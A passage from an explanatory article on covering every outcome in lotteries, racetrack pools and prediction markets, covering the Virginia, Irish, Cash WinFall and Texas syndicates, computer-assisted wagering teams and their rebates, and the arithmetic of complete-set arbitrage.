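| 3.3 million | $30.3 | $35.1 | $39.8 | $26.8 |
| 10 million | $36.9 | $42.8 | $48.7 | $31.1 |
| 20 million | $49.2 | $57.1 | $65.0 | $40.5 |
| 33.3 million | $69.5 | $80.5 | $91.5 | $57.4 |

The smaller prizes raised the break-even carryover because the syndicate had little or no advantage in winning them. If the crowd had bought 10 million tickets, the syndicate would have held 58% of all tickets. It would have won an average of 71% of the jackpot, because the crowd had a good chance of missing the one winning combination. The second prize, for matching five numbers and the bonus, had six winning combinations. The crowd was much less likely to miss all six, so the syndicate's average share would have been 61%. For the next prize, with 252 winning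 combinations, its average share would have been almost exactly 58%.

Free tickets were worth even less. The syndicate would have won about 1.68 million of them, but could use them only in the next drawing, after its own win had emptied the jackpot. Moffitt and Ziemba value them at about $150,000 in total. They calculate that, with 6.7 million crowd tickets, abolishing free plays would have lowered the break-even carryover by $3.4 million, compared with $2.9 million for cutting the take from 60% to 55%.

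These are averages, and a single drawing could turn out very differently. In one simulated drawing with 10 million crowd tickets, the carryover was $30 million, well below the break-even level. The syndicate still made $7.6 million because nobody else had the winning combination.

The analysis no longer applies to the current game. Since September 2022, the main draw has had a fixed $5 million jackpot, according to *All jackpot prizing will be awarded on final draw of current game* (2022), an announcement by Ontario's lottery operator, OLG. The growing jackpot is now in a separate draw. Because that draw always picks one of the tickets sold, a syndicate gains nothing there by buying combinations that other players left out.

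### Pools with few outcomes

Racetrack pools often have a lower take than lotteries, which helps a bettor who covers every outcome. In the worked example from the American model rules, the take was 18%, below the 23% limit. But a race has only a handful of possible winners, and thousands of people may bet on it. With so many bets on each horse, random differences between the bets almost cancel out, which reduces the advantage. The following original calculation estimates how much is left.

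Suppose a race has n horses, and horse i wins with probability pᵢ. Each of c people independently bets $1, choosing horse i with probability pᵢ, so the crowd's bets match the true probabilities on average. Another bettor knows these probabilities and divides a stake among all the horses in proportion to them. This stake is too small to affect the pool noticeably.

Let Kᵢ be the number of crowd bets on horse i. Before the take, a winning dollar on that horse pays c/Kᵢ. The bettor puts a fraction pᵢ of the stake on the horse, which wins with probability pᵢ, so the average payout per dollar staked is:

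sum over all horses of pᵢ × pᵢ × c × E[1/Kᵢ]

E[1/Kᵢ] is the average value of 1/Kᵢ. The number of bets Kᵢ has a mean of cpᵢ and a variance of cpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Because 1/Kᵢ is a convex function of Kᵢ, its average is slightly higher than 1/(cpᵢ). A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the curve near the mean, gives:

E[1/Kᵢ] ≈ 1/(cpᵢ) × (1 + (1 − pᵢ)/(cpᵢ))

Substituting this into the sum gives:

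average payout ≈ sum of (pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)/c) = 1 + (n − 1)/c

The expected gain before the take is therefore about (n − 1)/c, whether or not the horses are evenly matched.

With 8 horses and 10,000 bets, the gain is 7/10,000, or 0.07%. A take of 15% turns it into a loss of 14.9%. Betting more doesn't help. For a stake of s dollars, the same method gives an expected profit before the take of about:

s × c × (n − 1)/(s + c)²

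The syndicate's expected gain from the crowd is greatest when its total stake, s, equals the crowd's, c. In a race with n horses, that gain is (n − 1)/4 dollars. If the syndicate and the crowd each staked $10,000 on an eight-horse race, the syndicate would expect to gain $1.75 from the crowd and would pay $1,500 of its own stake to the operator.

The same formula gives a return of 25% for the 1,000-number lottery, close to the exact 26.4%. The two games differ in the number of bets per outcome, which is one in the lottery and 1,250 in the race. Random gaps in the crowd's betting are worth exploiting only when there are about as many outcomes as bets.

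The calculation assumes that everyone bets the same amount, but a few large bets can leave the pool less balanced. Suppose the eight horses are equally likely to win, and one more person puts $1,000 on a horse chosen at random. The small bettor's expected gain rises to about 4%, still well below the take. The crowd may also consistently misjudge some horses. A skilled bettor can gain much more from those mistakes, but needs better estimates of each horse's chances to do so.

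Racetracks also sell bets with far more outcomes. A bet on the winners of six races with eight horses each has 262,144 possible combinations. A crowd that places a few hundred thousand bets would leave many combinations uncovered, much as in a lottery.

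## Who has bought every ticket in a real lottery?

*Could this be Lotto's winner?* (Huang and Suo, 1992) reports that Stefan Mandel, a Romanian-born accountant, won an Australian state lottery in 1986 by covering every combination. Groups later tried the same in Virginia, Ireland and Texas. All three won the jackpot, although none managed to buy every ticket. In Massachusetts, other groups made steadier profits by buying only about 3% of the combinations, because the rules sometimes moved the jackpot into smaller prizes.

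| Lottery | Combinations | Share the group bought | Cost of its tickets | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, February 1992 | 7.06 million | 71–79% | $5.0–5.6 million | $27.0 million over 20 years, plus $0.66 million |
| Ireland, 1992 | 1.95 million | 80–92% | Just under £900,000 | About £969,000 |
| Massachusetts Cash WinFall, typical large bet | 9.37 million | 3% | $600,000 | Usually 15–20% more than the cost |
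| Texas, April 2023 | 25.8 million | At least 97% | About $26 million | $57.8 million in cash |

### Virginia, 1992

Australian states changed their laws to forbid large block purchases, so Mandel looked abroad. A syndicate linked to him, the International Lotto Fund, raised about $7.6 million from 2,500 investors. It chose a Virginia drawing on February 15, 1992, with a record jackpot of $27 million. Players picked six numbers out of 44, so buying all 7,059,052 combinations at $1 each would have cost about $7.1 million.

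The syndicate had trouble getting its money to Virginia. An Australian injunction barred it from moving funds overseas until eight days before the drawing. *Australian lotto link revealed* (Shean and Winston, 1992) reported that the first American bank to receive the syndicate's $7.2 million sent the money back because it was uncomfortable with so large a transfer. A second bank issued the cashier's cheques that the buyers took to supermarkets and convenience stores.

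*Winning the Lotto by the Melbourne Method* (Polster and Ross, 2011) gives the number of buyers as 35, while the Roanoke Times article *Jackpot going to Australia* (1992) gives about 60. The buyers ran out of time before they could buy every ticket. Estimates of how many they bought range from 5 million to 5.6 million, which left a 21% to 29% chance that they would miss the jackpot.

The syndicate held the only jackpot-winning ticket, which won $27,036,142, and its other tickets won $662,868, according to the federal court opinion in *International Lotto Fund v. Virginia Lottery Dept* (Williams, 1992). But the lottery paid the jackpot in 20 annual instalments. *Want to buy up entire lottery?* (Roanoke Times, 1992) estimated that these were worth $9 million to $12 million as a lump sum, roughly twice what the syndicate had spent on tickets.

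The purchase may still have been a bad bet. Lottery officials said that players had bought 96% of the combinations. If the syndicate bought 5.5 million of them, other players must have held about 82% of those it missed. Assuming that they had covered the syndicate's own combinations equally well, the possible results were:

- a 14% chance of winning the jackpot alone
- a 64% chance of sharing it
- a 22% chance of missing it

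If the other players picked at random, the syndicate's tickets were worth $4.0 million to $5.1 million on average, less than the $5.5 million they cost. Buying the remaining combinations would have removed the risk of missing the jackpot, but the syndicate would still have lost money on average. This estimate depends heavily on the officials' 96% figure. Mandel, while still denying any involvement, said that paying $7 million for $1.3 million a year "wouldn't be such a great deal".

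The syndicate then nearly lost the prize on a technicality. Virginia's rules required shops to sell tickets at their licensed locations, and the supermarket chain that issued the winning ticket had apparently taken payment at its head office. The lottery's director said this could make the ticket invalid (Fiske and Huang, 1992, *Syndicate's big winning ticket may be invalid*). He eventually agreed to pay, reportedly because it would have been hard to prove how the syndicate had bought that ticket.

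The lottery also withheld 34% of each payment for tax. Judge Williams ordered it to stop, but an appeals court overturned the order, as the Roanoke Times (1994) reported. The syndicate's members quarreled, and Mandel was bankrupt by 1995.

### Ireland, 1992

The Irish game was much smaller. Players picked six numbers out of 36 at 50p a try, so all 1,947,792 combinations cost about £974,000. The jackpot had rolled over to £1.7 million. For this drawing, the lottery also guaranteed £100 to every ticket that matched four numbers, instead of the usual £10 or so. A complete set of tickets includes 6,525 such winners, so this prize alone would return about two-thirds of the cost. Each of those tickets would pay £100 however many other people won.

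Stefan Klincewicz, an accountant, led a syndicate of 28 people. About a year beforehand, he asked the lottery whether he could buy every combination and get a single receipt. According to O'Doherty in *Beat the Lotto*, the lottery refused but told him he could mark all the cards. The rules required players to fill in their slips by hand, so Klincewicz's 18-year-old son spent about a year completing some 1.8 million rows.

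The lottery noticed a jump in sales on the Thursday before the Saturday drawing. Ray Bates, its director at the time, tells the story in *Ireland 1992* (Bates, 2025). He called the head of the Massachusetts lottery, who advised him to "let it happen", since the syndicate would increase sales and might have to share the jackpot anyway. Bates disagreed because he thought it was unfair for a syndicate to take a jackpot that regular players had built up over several drawings.

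Bates's contracts with shops had no clause about refusing sales, but each shop had a bond to protect the lottery if the shop failed to hand over its takings. When a shop's sales exceeded its bond, Bates switched off its terminal. The syndicate had to hire more buyers and send them further afield. On Saturday evening, its members arrived at the lottery's locked offices with boxes of unplayed slips and asked the staff to accept them.

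Bates estimates that the syndicate covered more than 90% of the combinations. Fowler puts the figure at 80% in *How to make a killing on the lottery*, but also reports a stake of nearly £900,000, which would have bought about 92%.

The syndicate had the winning combination, but so did two other players. Its third of the jackpot was £568,682, and Fowler reports about £400,000 more from smaller prizes, for a profit of around £70,000, or 8%. If one more player had shared the jackpot, the syndicate would have lost about £70,000. These figures are rough. The syndicate covered 92% of the combinations, so it should have won closer to £600,000 from the £100 prizes alone. But Bates also describes the profit as modest.

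### Massachusetts, 2004 to 2012

Players could profit from Cash WinFall without buying every combination. They paid $2 and picked six numbers out of 46. The jackpot was capped at $2 million, and if it reached the cap and nobody won, the lottery moved the money into the smaller prizes. This "roll-down" made those prizes 5 to 10 times larger than normal, according to The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall’s flaws* (2012). Matching five numbers usually paid $4,000, but could pay more than $40,000 in a roll-down.

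In those drawings, the average ticket was worth more than $2 no matter who bought it, but the large groups got a more reliable return. Someone with ten tickets would probably win little, while 300,000 tickets would include, on average, about 375 that matched four numbers and eight that matched five. The groups found that spending at least $600,000 would usually earn a profit of 15% to 20%. That profit came mainly from the carryover, so they didn't need to exploit gaps in the crowd's tickets.

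James Harvey, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found the opportunity while looking for a final-term project. In February 2005, he and about 50 others spent $1,000 and won about $3,000, according to The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012). They kept reinvesting until they could buy 300,000 tickets at a time. Over seven years, the MIT group bet $17 million to $18 million. The state's inspector general estimated its profit at $3.5 million or more, assuming a return of at least 20%, but Harvey wouldn't disclose the actual figure. Together, the betting groups spent about $40 million and won an estimated $48 million.

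The main danger was that someone would match all six numbers and take the jackpot before it could roll down. By August 2011, players had claimed the jackpot only once, according to The Tech (2011). The groups also competed with one another for the smaller prizes, so Harvey adjusted his purchases based on how much he expected the others to bet.

In August 2010, the MIT group avoided most of this competition by buying 700,000 tickets for $1.4 million, enough to push the jackpot to $2 million by itself and trigger a roll-down that the public wasn't expecting. The group held more than 80% of the tickets in the drawing, so other players had at most about 175,000. Their chance of winning the jackpot, which would have prevented the roll-down, was less than 2%.

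Lottery officials knew about the groups for years. The inspector general found no illicit activity, but found that shops had broken rules with some officials' consent, according to the Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General*. Some shops let the groups operate terminals themselves, and the lottery waived its daily sales limit of $5,000 per terminal.

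After the *Boston Globe* exposed the arrangement in 2011, the lottery stopped granting waivers and halved the limit. At the new limit, a $600,000 order would have taken 240 days on one terminal. The groups stopped betting, and the state ended the game in 2012.

### Texas, 2023

The Texas purchase came closest to covering every combination and made the largest profit. By April 22, 2023, the advertised Lotto Texas jackpot had reached $95 million. Tickets cost $1, and there were 25,827,165 possible combinations. A group called Rook TX spent about $26 million to buy nearly all of them, according to KERA News' *Former Texas Lottery chief heads to court*. Four retailers processed more than 25 million tickets over several days.

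Lottery.com, a courier company that buys tickets for customers who order online, helped the group. Workers scanned QR codes to enter the combinations into the terminals instead of marking millions of slips by hand. The Texas Lottery Commission, the state agency that ran the game, reportedly supplied extra terminals and ticket paper.

Greg Potts, a lawyer for Lottery.com, later told state senators that the company had gone ahead only after hearing that it could do so legally. "We fully expected that they would laugh at us," he said, as quoted in The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery remains in lawmakers’ sights despite move to ban third-party sales*.

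Rook TX was the only winner. Two months later, it collected a single payment of $57.8 million (Vertuno, 2025, *Texas lottery boss resigns amid investigations into online buying*). The result would have been very different if it had shared the jackpot with other winners. The table assumes a cost of $26 million and leaves out smaller prizes, tax and expenses.

| Number of winning tickets | Group's share of the jackpot | Profit or loss | Return |
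|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $57.8 million | +$31.8 million | +122% |
| 2 | $28.9 million | +$2.9 million | +11% |
| 3 | $19.3 million | −$6.7 million | −26% |

In the April 2007 Lotto Texas drawing discussed earlier, players bought 4.2 million tickets. If other players had bought three times as many in 2023 and picked their numbers at random, Rook TX would have had a 61% chance of winning alone, a 30% chance of sharing the jackpot with one other ticket and a 9% chance of sharing it with two or more. Its expected return would have been about 76%. Other players would have had to buy about 49 million tickets to reduce that return to zero.

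### The Texas investigations and indictments

The commission at first defended the drawing and said it had found no violations of the law or its own rules. Investigators later concluded that some of the retailers had used the QR codes without authorisation.

The purchase became a major political issue in February 2025, after a customer of another courier company won an $83.5 million jackpot. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas Rangers, a state police unit, to investigate both wins. At a Senate hearing that month, the commission's director, Ryan Mindell, said that the group behind the 2023 win had attempted another bulk purchase in December 2024. Officials had noticed suspicious activity and blocked the purchase. Potts confirmed at the same hearing that the US Justice Department was investigating Lottery.com and its former executives.

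Mindell resigned in April 2025. In June, Abbott signed a law that abolished the commission and restricted bulk sales. The commission closed on September 1, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation took over the lottery.

The criminal case began in April 2026:

- **April 14:** A grand jury indicted Gary Grief, who had run the commission at the time of the 2023 drawing. Prosecutors dropped the case three days later, citing "prosecutorial discretion", according to Ayden Runnels of The Texas Tribune.
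- **April 21:** A grand jury indicted Grief again, and also indicted the commission, according to the Travis County District Attorney’s Office (2026). KERA News dates these indictments to May.
- **August 21:** Evans (2026), in *Former Texas Lottery Commission, director face new indictments in Travis County*, reported the prosecutor's announcement of the April 21 indictments.

The charge is abuse of official capacity, a first-degree felony in this case. Prosecutors allege that the commission knowingly misused government property, services or staff in connection with the drawing, and that Grief authorised it. Grief denies wrongdoing. His lawyer called the indictment "the product of politics", Runnels reported.

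It is well established that the group bought nearly every combination using dozens of terminals, and that the state paid the prize. No court has decided whether officials committed a crime by helping. The two indictments are against the agency and its former director, not the ticket buyers, and KERA News notes that the strategy itself wasn't necessarily illegal.

The lottery's future is also uncertain. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas bills would end the lottery or ban drawing games* (December 2026) reported on two bills filed in the state Senate for the 2027 session. One would abolish the lottery, and the other would allow only games without drawings.

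### What made these purchases difficult?

A computer can list every combination in seconds, but turning that list into tickets was hard. In Massachusetts, a shop could take several hours to process 10,000 tickets. At three hours per 10,000, the Texas order would have taken one terminal more than 320 days of nonstop work. AI agents could do the planning and bookkeeping for such a purchase, but they would face the same bottleneck wherever a lottery sells only printed tickets.

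Some lotteries make it easier to buy every combination by selling single tickets that cover many. Polster and Ross describe an Australian ticket that covered 38,760 combinations for about $25,000. Virginia sold each combination separately, so Mandel's buyers needed millions of individual entries.

A large purchase also needs the operator's cooperation, or at least its inattention. Operators have a financial reason to help, because they keep a share of every ticket sold. The syndicates' wins in Virginia and Ireland did not drive away ordinary players, which might have given operators a reason to refuse. Roanoke Times (1992) reports that Virginia's ordinary sales rose by about 15% after the Australian win, and that the lottery's director attributed the increase to the publicity. Bates says that later Irish drawings were unaffected. Both cases support the assumption that ordinary players keep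 buying tickets after a syndicate wins.

Harvey's group started with $1,000 and grew by reinvesting its winnings, which was possible because Cash WinFall rewarded partial coverage and offered a roll-down every few months. Groups that aimed to buy every combination needed most of the money up front. Mandel raised it from investors and reportedly earned A$3 million in commission for selling them shares.

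A buyer with enough money, time and terminals may still have to share the jackpot. "That's a punt we're willing to take," Mandel said. If a second syndicate had also bought every combination in Texas, each would have earned at most 11% before smaller prizes, and a third winner would have left both with a loss.

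## How do computer betting teams profit in racetrack pools?

Racetracks accept bets by computer, so they don't have the bottleneck that slowed the lottery syndicates. AmTote, which processes bets for many American tracks, can take up to 2,000 bets a second from one customer, according to Elite Turf Club's *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024). Elite, a platform for professional gamblers who bet this way, has 12 to 20 customers at a time, and each must bet at least $20 million a year.

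The industry calls this computer-assisted wagering, or CAW. The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the state's main tracks, defines it as placing more than six bets a second (McKenna, 2026). Elite's customers are individuals, but they all employ staff, so people in racing usually call them teams.

As many as two dozen teams probably account for 25% to 35% of all the money bet on American racing, according to an estimate in Daily Racing Form (2026). Their share was only 8% in 2003, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against track operators. *US horse racing wagers jump by 10% in October* (Pilling, 2026) reports that bettors staked $958.7 million on American races in October 2026. At the estimated share, the teams bet $240 million to $335 million of that.

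### Finding underbet horses

A team's program estimates each horse's chance of winning and compares it with the payout implied by the money in the pool. It bets on horses that pay more than their chances justify. The program also has to allow for how its own bets change the payout, so it waits until just before the pool closes, as Daily Racing Form (2025) explains.

Suppose the crowd in the three-horse pool described earlier has bet too much on the outsider, horse C. The take is 20%, and the team receives a rebate of 10 cents per dollar staked.

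| Horse | Share of the pool | True chance | Payout per $1 if it wins | Average payout per $1 | With the rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | $1.60 | $0.96 | $1.06 |
| B | 30% | 30% | $2.67 | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| C | 20% | 10% | $4.00 | $0.40 | $0.50 |

Horse A is the best bet in the race, but without the rebate it still loses 4%. The crowd's mistake offsets 16 cents of the 20-cent take on each dollar bet, and the rebate more than covers the other 4 cents.

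Betting on all three horses would waste this advantage. Even if the team divided its money according to the true chances, it would get back an average of only about 86 cents per dollar bet, plus the rebate, because some of the money would go on B and C.

If the crowd had judged the race correctly, every horse would return an average of 80 cents for each dollar bet, so betting on all of them would make the return more certain but no higher on average. With so few horses, random gaps in the crowd's bets would add almost nothing to that return.

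Bettors commonly bet too much on outsiders, a mistake known as the favourite–longshot bias. Researchers have documented it at racetracks since the 1940s, although its size varies between countries and some pools show little of it. It may be because people overestimate small chances or because they enjoy the possibility of a large win. On its own, the bias is usually too small to make betting on favourites profitable after the take.

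The size of the pool also limits the team's profit. In the example, with $1,000 of other bets, a $30 bet on A would lower A's payout to about $1.55 and leave an expected profit of about $1, including the rebate. A bet of more than $71 would have an expected loss. If two teams each bet $40 on A without knowing about the other, both would have a small expected loss, although either bet alone would have an expected profit of about $1.

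### Rebates on the take

When a team bets through a platform, the track charges the platform a host fee. The platform pays its costs from the rest of the take and can return some of the remainder to the team as a rebate. These rebates often amount to half the take, according to the economists Gramm and McKinney in *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*.

TrueNicks' *Balance Between CAW, Retail Market Sought in California* notes that many teams would lose money without rebates. Elite Turf Club reports that Santa Anita, a track in California, doesn't want teams to get back much more than 90% of what they stake. Most of the track's pools have a host fee of 8.75%, according to BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*. In a pool with a 20% take, that would leave 11.25% for the rebate and the platform's costs. A team that got back 90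 cents per dollar from the pool could therefore profit by at most 1.25 cents after the rebate.

The track can discourage teams by raising this fee. Santa Anita charges 11.75% on win bets, out of a take of 15.43%, which leaves little for a rebate. In the year to June 2025, teams supplied 22.9% of the money bet across all of Santa Anita's pools but only 11.2% of the money in the win pool. The fee may not explain the whole difference, because win bets also give a program less to exploit than bets with many combinations.

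An AI agent could do similar calculations and place bets through an ordinary account. Elite's president, Scott Daruty, told BloodHorse that customers of the major betting sites can already automate their bets. But an agent without a rebate would need much better predictions than a team with one. In the example, it would lose 4 cents per dollar on the same horse that earned the team 6 cents.

### Bets on several races

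The Pick 5 and Pick 6 are the racetrack bets most like a lottery, because a bettor must name the winners of five or six races in a row. Five races with eight horses each have 32,768 possible combinations. At New York's 50-cent minimum, buying them all would cost $16,384.

If nobody picks every winner, the track typically pays part of the pool to whoever came closest and carries the rest over. Some tracks also offer a jackpot version, in which the carryover goes only to a sole winner. If several people have the winning combination, they share part of that day's money and the carryover keeps growing. A team that covers the likely combinations gains little from a jackpot carryover, because other people will usually have bought the same ones.

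On certain days, often the last of a racing season, the track must pay out the whole pool. This compulsory payout works much like the Massachusetts roll-down.

This original calculation shows how a carryover changes the value of each combination. Suppose the crowd independently buys $400,000 of 50-cent Pick 5 tickets on a compulsory payout day. The take is 15% and the carryover is $100,000, which leaves $440,000 to pay out. In each race, the eight horses have chances of 30%, 20%, 15%, 12%, 9%, 7%, 4% and 3%, and the crowd's bets match these chances on average.

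| Combination | Chance of winning | Average number of crowd tickets | Average value of one extra 50-cent ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five favourites | 1 in 412 | 1,944 | 55 cents |
| All five 3% outsiders | 1 in 41 million | 0.02 | 1 cent |

A ticket on the five favourites is a good bet even though it would share the pool with nearly 2,000 others if it won. A ticket on the five outsiders would probably collect the whole $440,000 if it won, but its chance of winning is so small that it is almost worthless.

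A ticket is worth more than 50 cents if its chance of winning is better than about 1 in 330,000. Roughly three-quarters of the combinations have a better chance than that. A team that bought one ticket on each of them would spend about $12,000 and expect a return of about 12%. If it bought all 32,768 combinations, its expected return would fall to about 1%, because the extra tickets would cost about $4,000 and include the winning combination only about 1% of the time.

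Racetrack combinations, unlike lottery combinations, aren't equally likely to win, so a team does better by covering a broad range of them and leaving out the least likely. It also has an advantage over ordinary players, who usually pick a few horses in each race and buy every combination of them, including some that are poor bets.

As in a lottery, a carryover can attract too many bettors. In the example, the carryover exceeds the operator's cut only while total stakes are below about $667,000. Above that, a team would again need a rebate, better predictions or large gaps in the crowd's tickets.

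### Late changes in the odds

Because teams bet at the last moment, ordinary bettors often receive a much lower payout than they saw when they bet. In *I Think We've Got A Problem* (Ross, 2025), a Kentucky state representative describes backing a horse at 21–1 that won at 8–1. Elite says that the final odds are available 13 to 17 seconds after betting closes, so the displayed odds can change while the horses are running.

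Gramm and McKinney measured how much of each pool arrived in the final update before betting closed at Aqueduct, a New York track. An exacta bettor must pick the first two horses in order, and a trifecta bettor the first three. The New York Racing Association (NYRA) barred computer betting teams from the Late Pick 5 and restricted their betting in the win pool, but let them bet freely in all other pools.

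| Pool | Share bet in the final update, 2022 | Share bet in the final update, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 11.0% | 16.8% |
| Exacta | 17.5% | 44.3% |
| Trifecta | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Early Pick 5 | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| Late Pick 5 | 2.2% | 9.4% |

The two Pick 5 pools are the best comparison because they had the same minimum bet and take. The gap between them grew from about 6 percentage points to 19, which suggests teams supplied roughly a fifth of the money in the Early Pick 5. The estimates for the other pools are less reliable, since people may place some types of bets later for other reasons.

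Teams aren't the only cause of late odds changes. Daruty said that teams supplied 30% of the money bet at Santa Anita in the final minute, so other bettors supplied 70%. In autumn 2025, teams had almost no money in Santa Anita's win pool, yet in 15% of races the winning horse's payout fell by at least 10% in the last 30 seconds.

### Who pays for the teams' winnings?

Elite Turf Club's letter gives a simple estimate of the cost to other bettors. Suppose teams have staked $20,000 of a $100,000 pool and the take is 20%. If the teams did no better than average, they would get back $16,000. If they get back $18,000 instead, the other bettors receive $2,000 less and lose 22.5% of their money rather than 20%.

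Daruty's figures for actual customers show a smaller change. The share of stakes that customers of XpressBet, an ordinary betting site, got back in winnings fell by 1.6% over ten years. Daruty argued that skilled gamblers were already beating the public before the teams arrived, and that others would replace the teams if they left. His argument is plausible, but XpressBet and Elite have the same majority owner, and the comparison can't show what would have happened without the teams.

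Defenders of the teams also say that the teams' bets make the pools larger and help fund prizes for horse owners. Elite estimates that about 4% of what teams bet at the Californian tracks Santa Anita and Del Mar goes towards prize money.

Another argument is that the teams make the odds more accurate. In the three-horse example, their $30 bet on A would raise the payout on C, the outsider, from $4.00 to $4.12, so people who overbet C would lose slightly less. But anyone who had already backed A would receive less, and no one could use the improved odds because betting would have closed.

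The Illinois Racing Board reported that some ordinary bettors say they bet less or have stopped because of the teams. In the First Amended Complaint, one plaintiff says he quit, and several others say they cut back sharply. Racetrack bettors therefore seem less likely to keep playing than lottery players, who kept buying tickets after syndicates won.

The lawsuit began in October 2025, and the amended version has seven plaintiffs. They allege that NYRA, Churchill Downs, the Stronach Group and several betting companies engaged in racketeering by giving teams rebates and faster access while presenting the pools as fair. Some defendants own the platforms the teams use. Stronach owns 80% of Elite and NYRA owns the rest, while Churchill Downs owns a rival platform, Velocity.

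Elite and AmTote called the claims meritless and compared rebates to airline miles (*Elite Turf Club, AmTote Statement On Lawsuit*, Standardbred Canada, 2025). Elite also says that teams receive the same pool data as everyone else, can't bet after the pools close and can't cancel bets. In September 2026, the defendants asked a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs couldn't identify any financial losses caused by the alleged system (*Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*, Conneller, 2026).

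### What happened when tracks restricted the teams?

In 2021, NYRA stopped teams from betting in its win pool during the last two minutes before a race. Del Mar and Santa Anita introduced similar rules in 2025. At Santa Anita's autumn meeting, team bets in the win pool fell from $2.64 million to less than $75,000. Daruty said that the teams' betting across all pools fell by nearly $8.5 million, which reduced host fees by about $750,000 over 16 days.

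In February 2026, NYRA extended its limits to other pools. Teams can't place more than six bets a second in the final minute, and they can't bet on the Pick 5 or Pick 6 at all, according to Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*. By late May, NYRA's measure of late changes in exacta payouts had fallen from 5.95 to 2.59. Team betting was down 48.4%, while other betting was down 2.6%.

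Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reported that two teams that left NYRA's pools accounted for most of the decline. Most of the other teams moved their bets to just before the cut-off, and many also kept betting after it at the slower permitted speed.

The summer results were better for NYRA. At the five-day Belmont Stakes festival in June, team betting fell from $40.0 million to $22.1 million, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *2026 Belmont Stakes Day* (2026). Other bettors staked 12.7% more than the year before, so total betting rose 1.1%, as Thoroughbred Daily News' *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026) reported. The Saratoga summer meeting then took a record $905.4 million in bets, even though team betting fell about 29%.

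These results suggest that a track can restrict teams without a lasting fall in total betting, but they don't prove that the limits brought ordinary bettors back, because weather and the quality of the races also affect how much people bet. Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) notes that NYRA defines computer-assisted wagering by speed. If NYRA counts a team's slower bets as ordinary ones, some of the apparent growth in ordinary betting could have come from the teams.

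## Does buying every outcome pay in a prediction market?

Usually it doesn't, and when it does, the profit has a different source from the one in a lottery. A complete set of contracts pays $1 however many other people hold the winning contract. The buyer never shares a prize, so gains nothing if the crowd has neglected the outcome that wins. The profit depends only on what the contracts cost:

profit per set = $1 − sum of the asking prices − fees

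A contract's asking price is the lowest price at which anyone currently offers to sell it. The formula doesn't include the size of the crowd, which determined the lottery syndicate's return.

Crowds in prediction markets still make mistakes, but everyone can see them. When the asking prices for all the outcomes add up to 96 cents, less than the $1 payout, the first trader to buy the cheap contracts takes the profit and removes the opportunity. In a lottery, neither a syndicate nor its rivals know which combinations the crowd has missed, so the mistakes last until the drawing.

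### A market with four outcomes

Suppose four candidates are running in an election, and the order books list these contracts for sale.

| Candidate | Cheapest offer | Next offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 at 40 cents | 500 at 41 cents |
| B | 200 at 28 cents | 600 at 29 cents |
| C | 500 at 18 cents | 500 at 20 cents |
| D | 400 at 10 cents | 500 at 12 cents |

A set of one contract on each outcome costs 96 cents at the cheapest offers, but only 200 contracts on B are available at B's lowest price, so each set after the first 200 costs more. The exchange also charges half a cent per contract, or 2 cents per set.

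| Complete sets | Price per set | Profit per set after fees | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 96 cents | 2 cents | $4 |
| Next 100 | 97 cents | 1 cent | $1 |
| Next 100 | 98 cents | 0 | $0 |
| Next 100 | $1.00 | −2 cents | −$2 |

A trader should stop after 300 sets, which cost $295 including fees and pay $300, for a profit of $5, or 1.7%. Without fees, the trader could have bought 400 sets and made $13.

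An owner who split this purchase among ten AI agents would make the same $5, because together they would still buy 300 sets. Coordination would only stop the agents from bidding against one another. In the 1,000-number lottery, by contrast, a group could expect a profit if its members bought different tickets, but a loss if they chose independently.

The trader also has to buy four contracts in four separate order books. If someone else takes the offers on D first and the next seller wants 15 cents, the set costs $1.01 plus fees. The trader must then either buy D and lose 3 cents per set or keep only the other three contracts, which are worthless if D wins.

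### Automated market makers

As noted earlier, an automated market maker with a logarithmic cost function always charges $1 for a complete set before fees. Adding s contracts on every outcome shows why:

C(q₁ + s, …, qₙ + s) = b × ln(e^(s/b) × (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))) = s + C(q₁, …, qₙ)

The factor e^(s/b) is common to every term, so it comes out of the sum, and b times its logarithm is s. Buying s complete sets therefore costs exactly s dollars, regardless of current prices or order size.

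Splitting the order among several agents doesn't change the total paid. Each agent pays the change in C from its own trade, so the intermediate values cancel when the payments are added. In *Non-Convex Market Makers*, Cotton (2026) calls such a market maker path-independent because its total charge depends only on where trading starts and ends.

In the earlier market, with two outcomes at 50 cents each and b = 100, one agent buys 50 contracts on the first outcome for $28.09, which lowers the price of the second to 38 cents. Another agent then buys 50 contracts on the second outcome for $21.91. Together they have paid $50 for 50 complete sets.

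The total can change if an outsider trades between the two purchases, so by waiting, the agents are betting on which way the price will move. If the outsider buys 50 more contracts on the first outcome, the second agent pays $16.08, and the pair make $5.83. If the outsider buys 50 on the second outcome instead, the second agent pays $28.09, and the pair lose $6.19.

Operators often add a fee because without one, a trader can buy contracts and immediately sell them back at no cost. Cotton shows that a fixed fee per contract works like a gap between buying and selling prices. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, a complete set of contracts on four outcomes would cost $1.04.

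The guarantee applies only within a single market. If an operator runs separate automated markets on related events, their prices can be inconsistent with one another. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) tested designs that link such markets to remove the inconsistencies.

### How much have traders made on Polymarket?

Polymarket calls the contract on a candidate's victory YES and the opposite contract NO. With four candidates, a trader can buy YES on all of them, which pays $1, or NO on all of them, which pays $3 because three candidates must lose.

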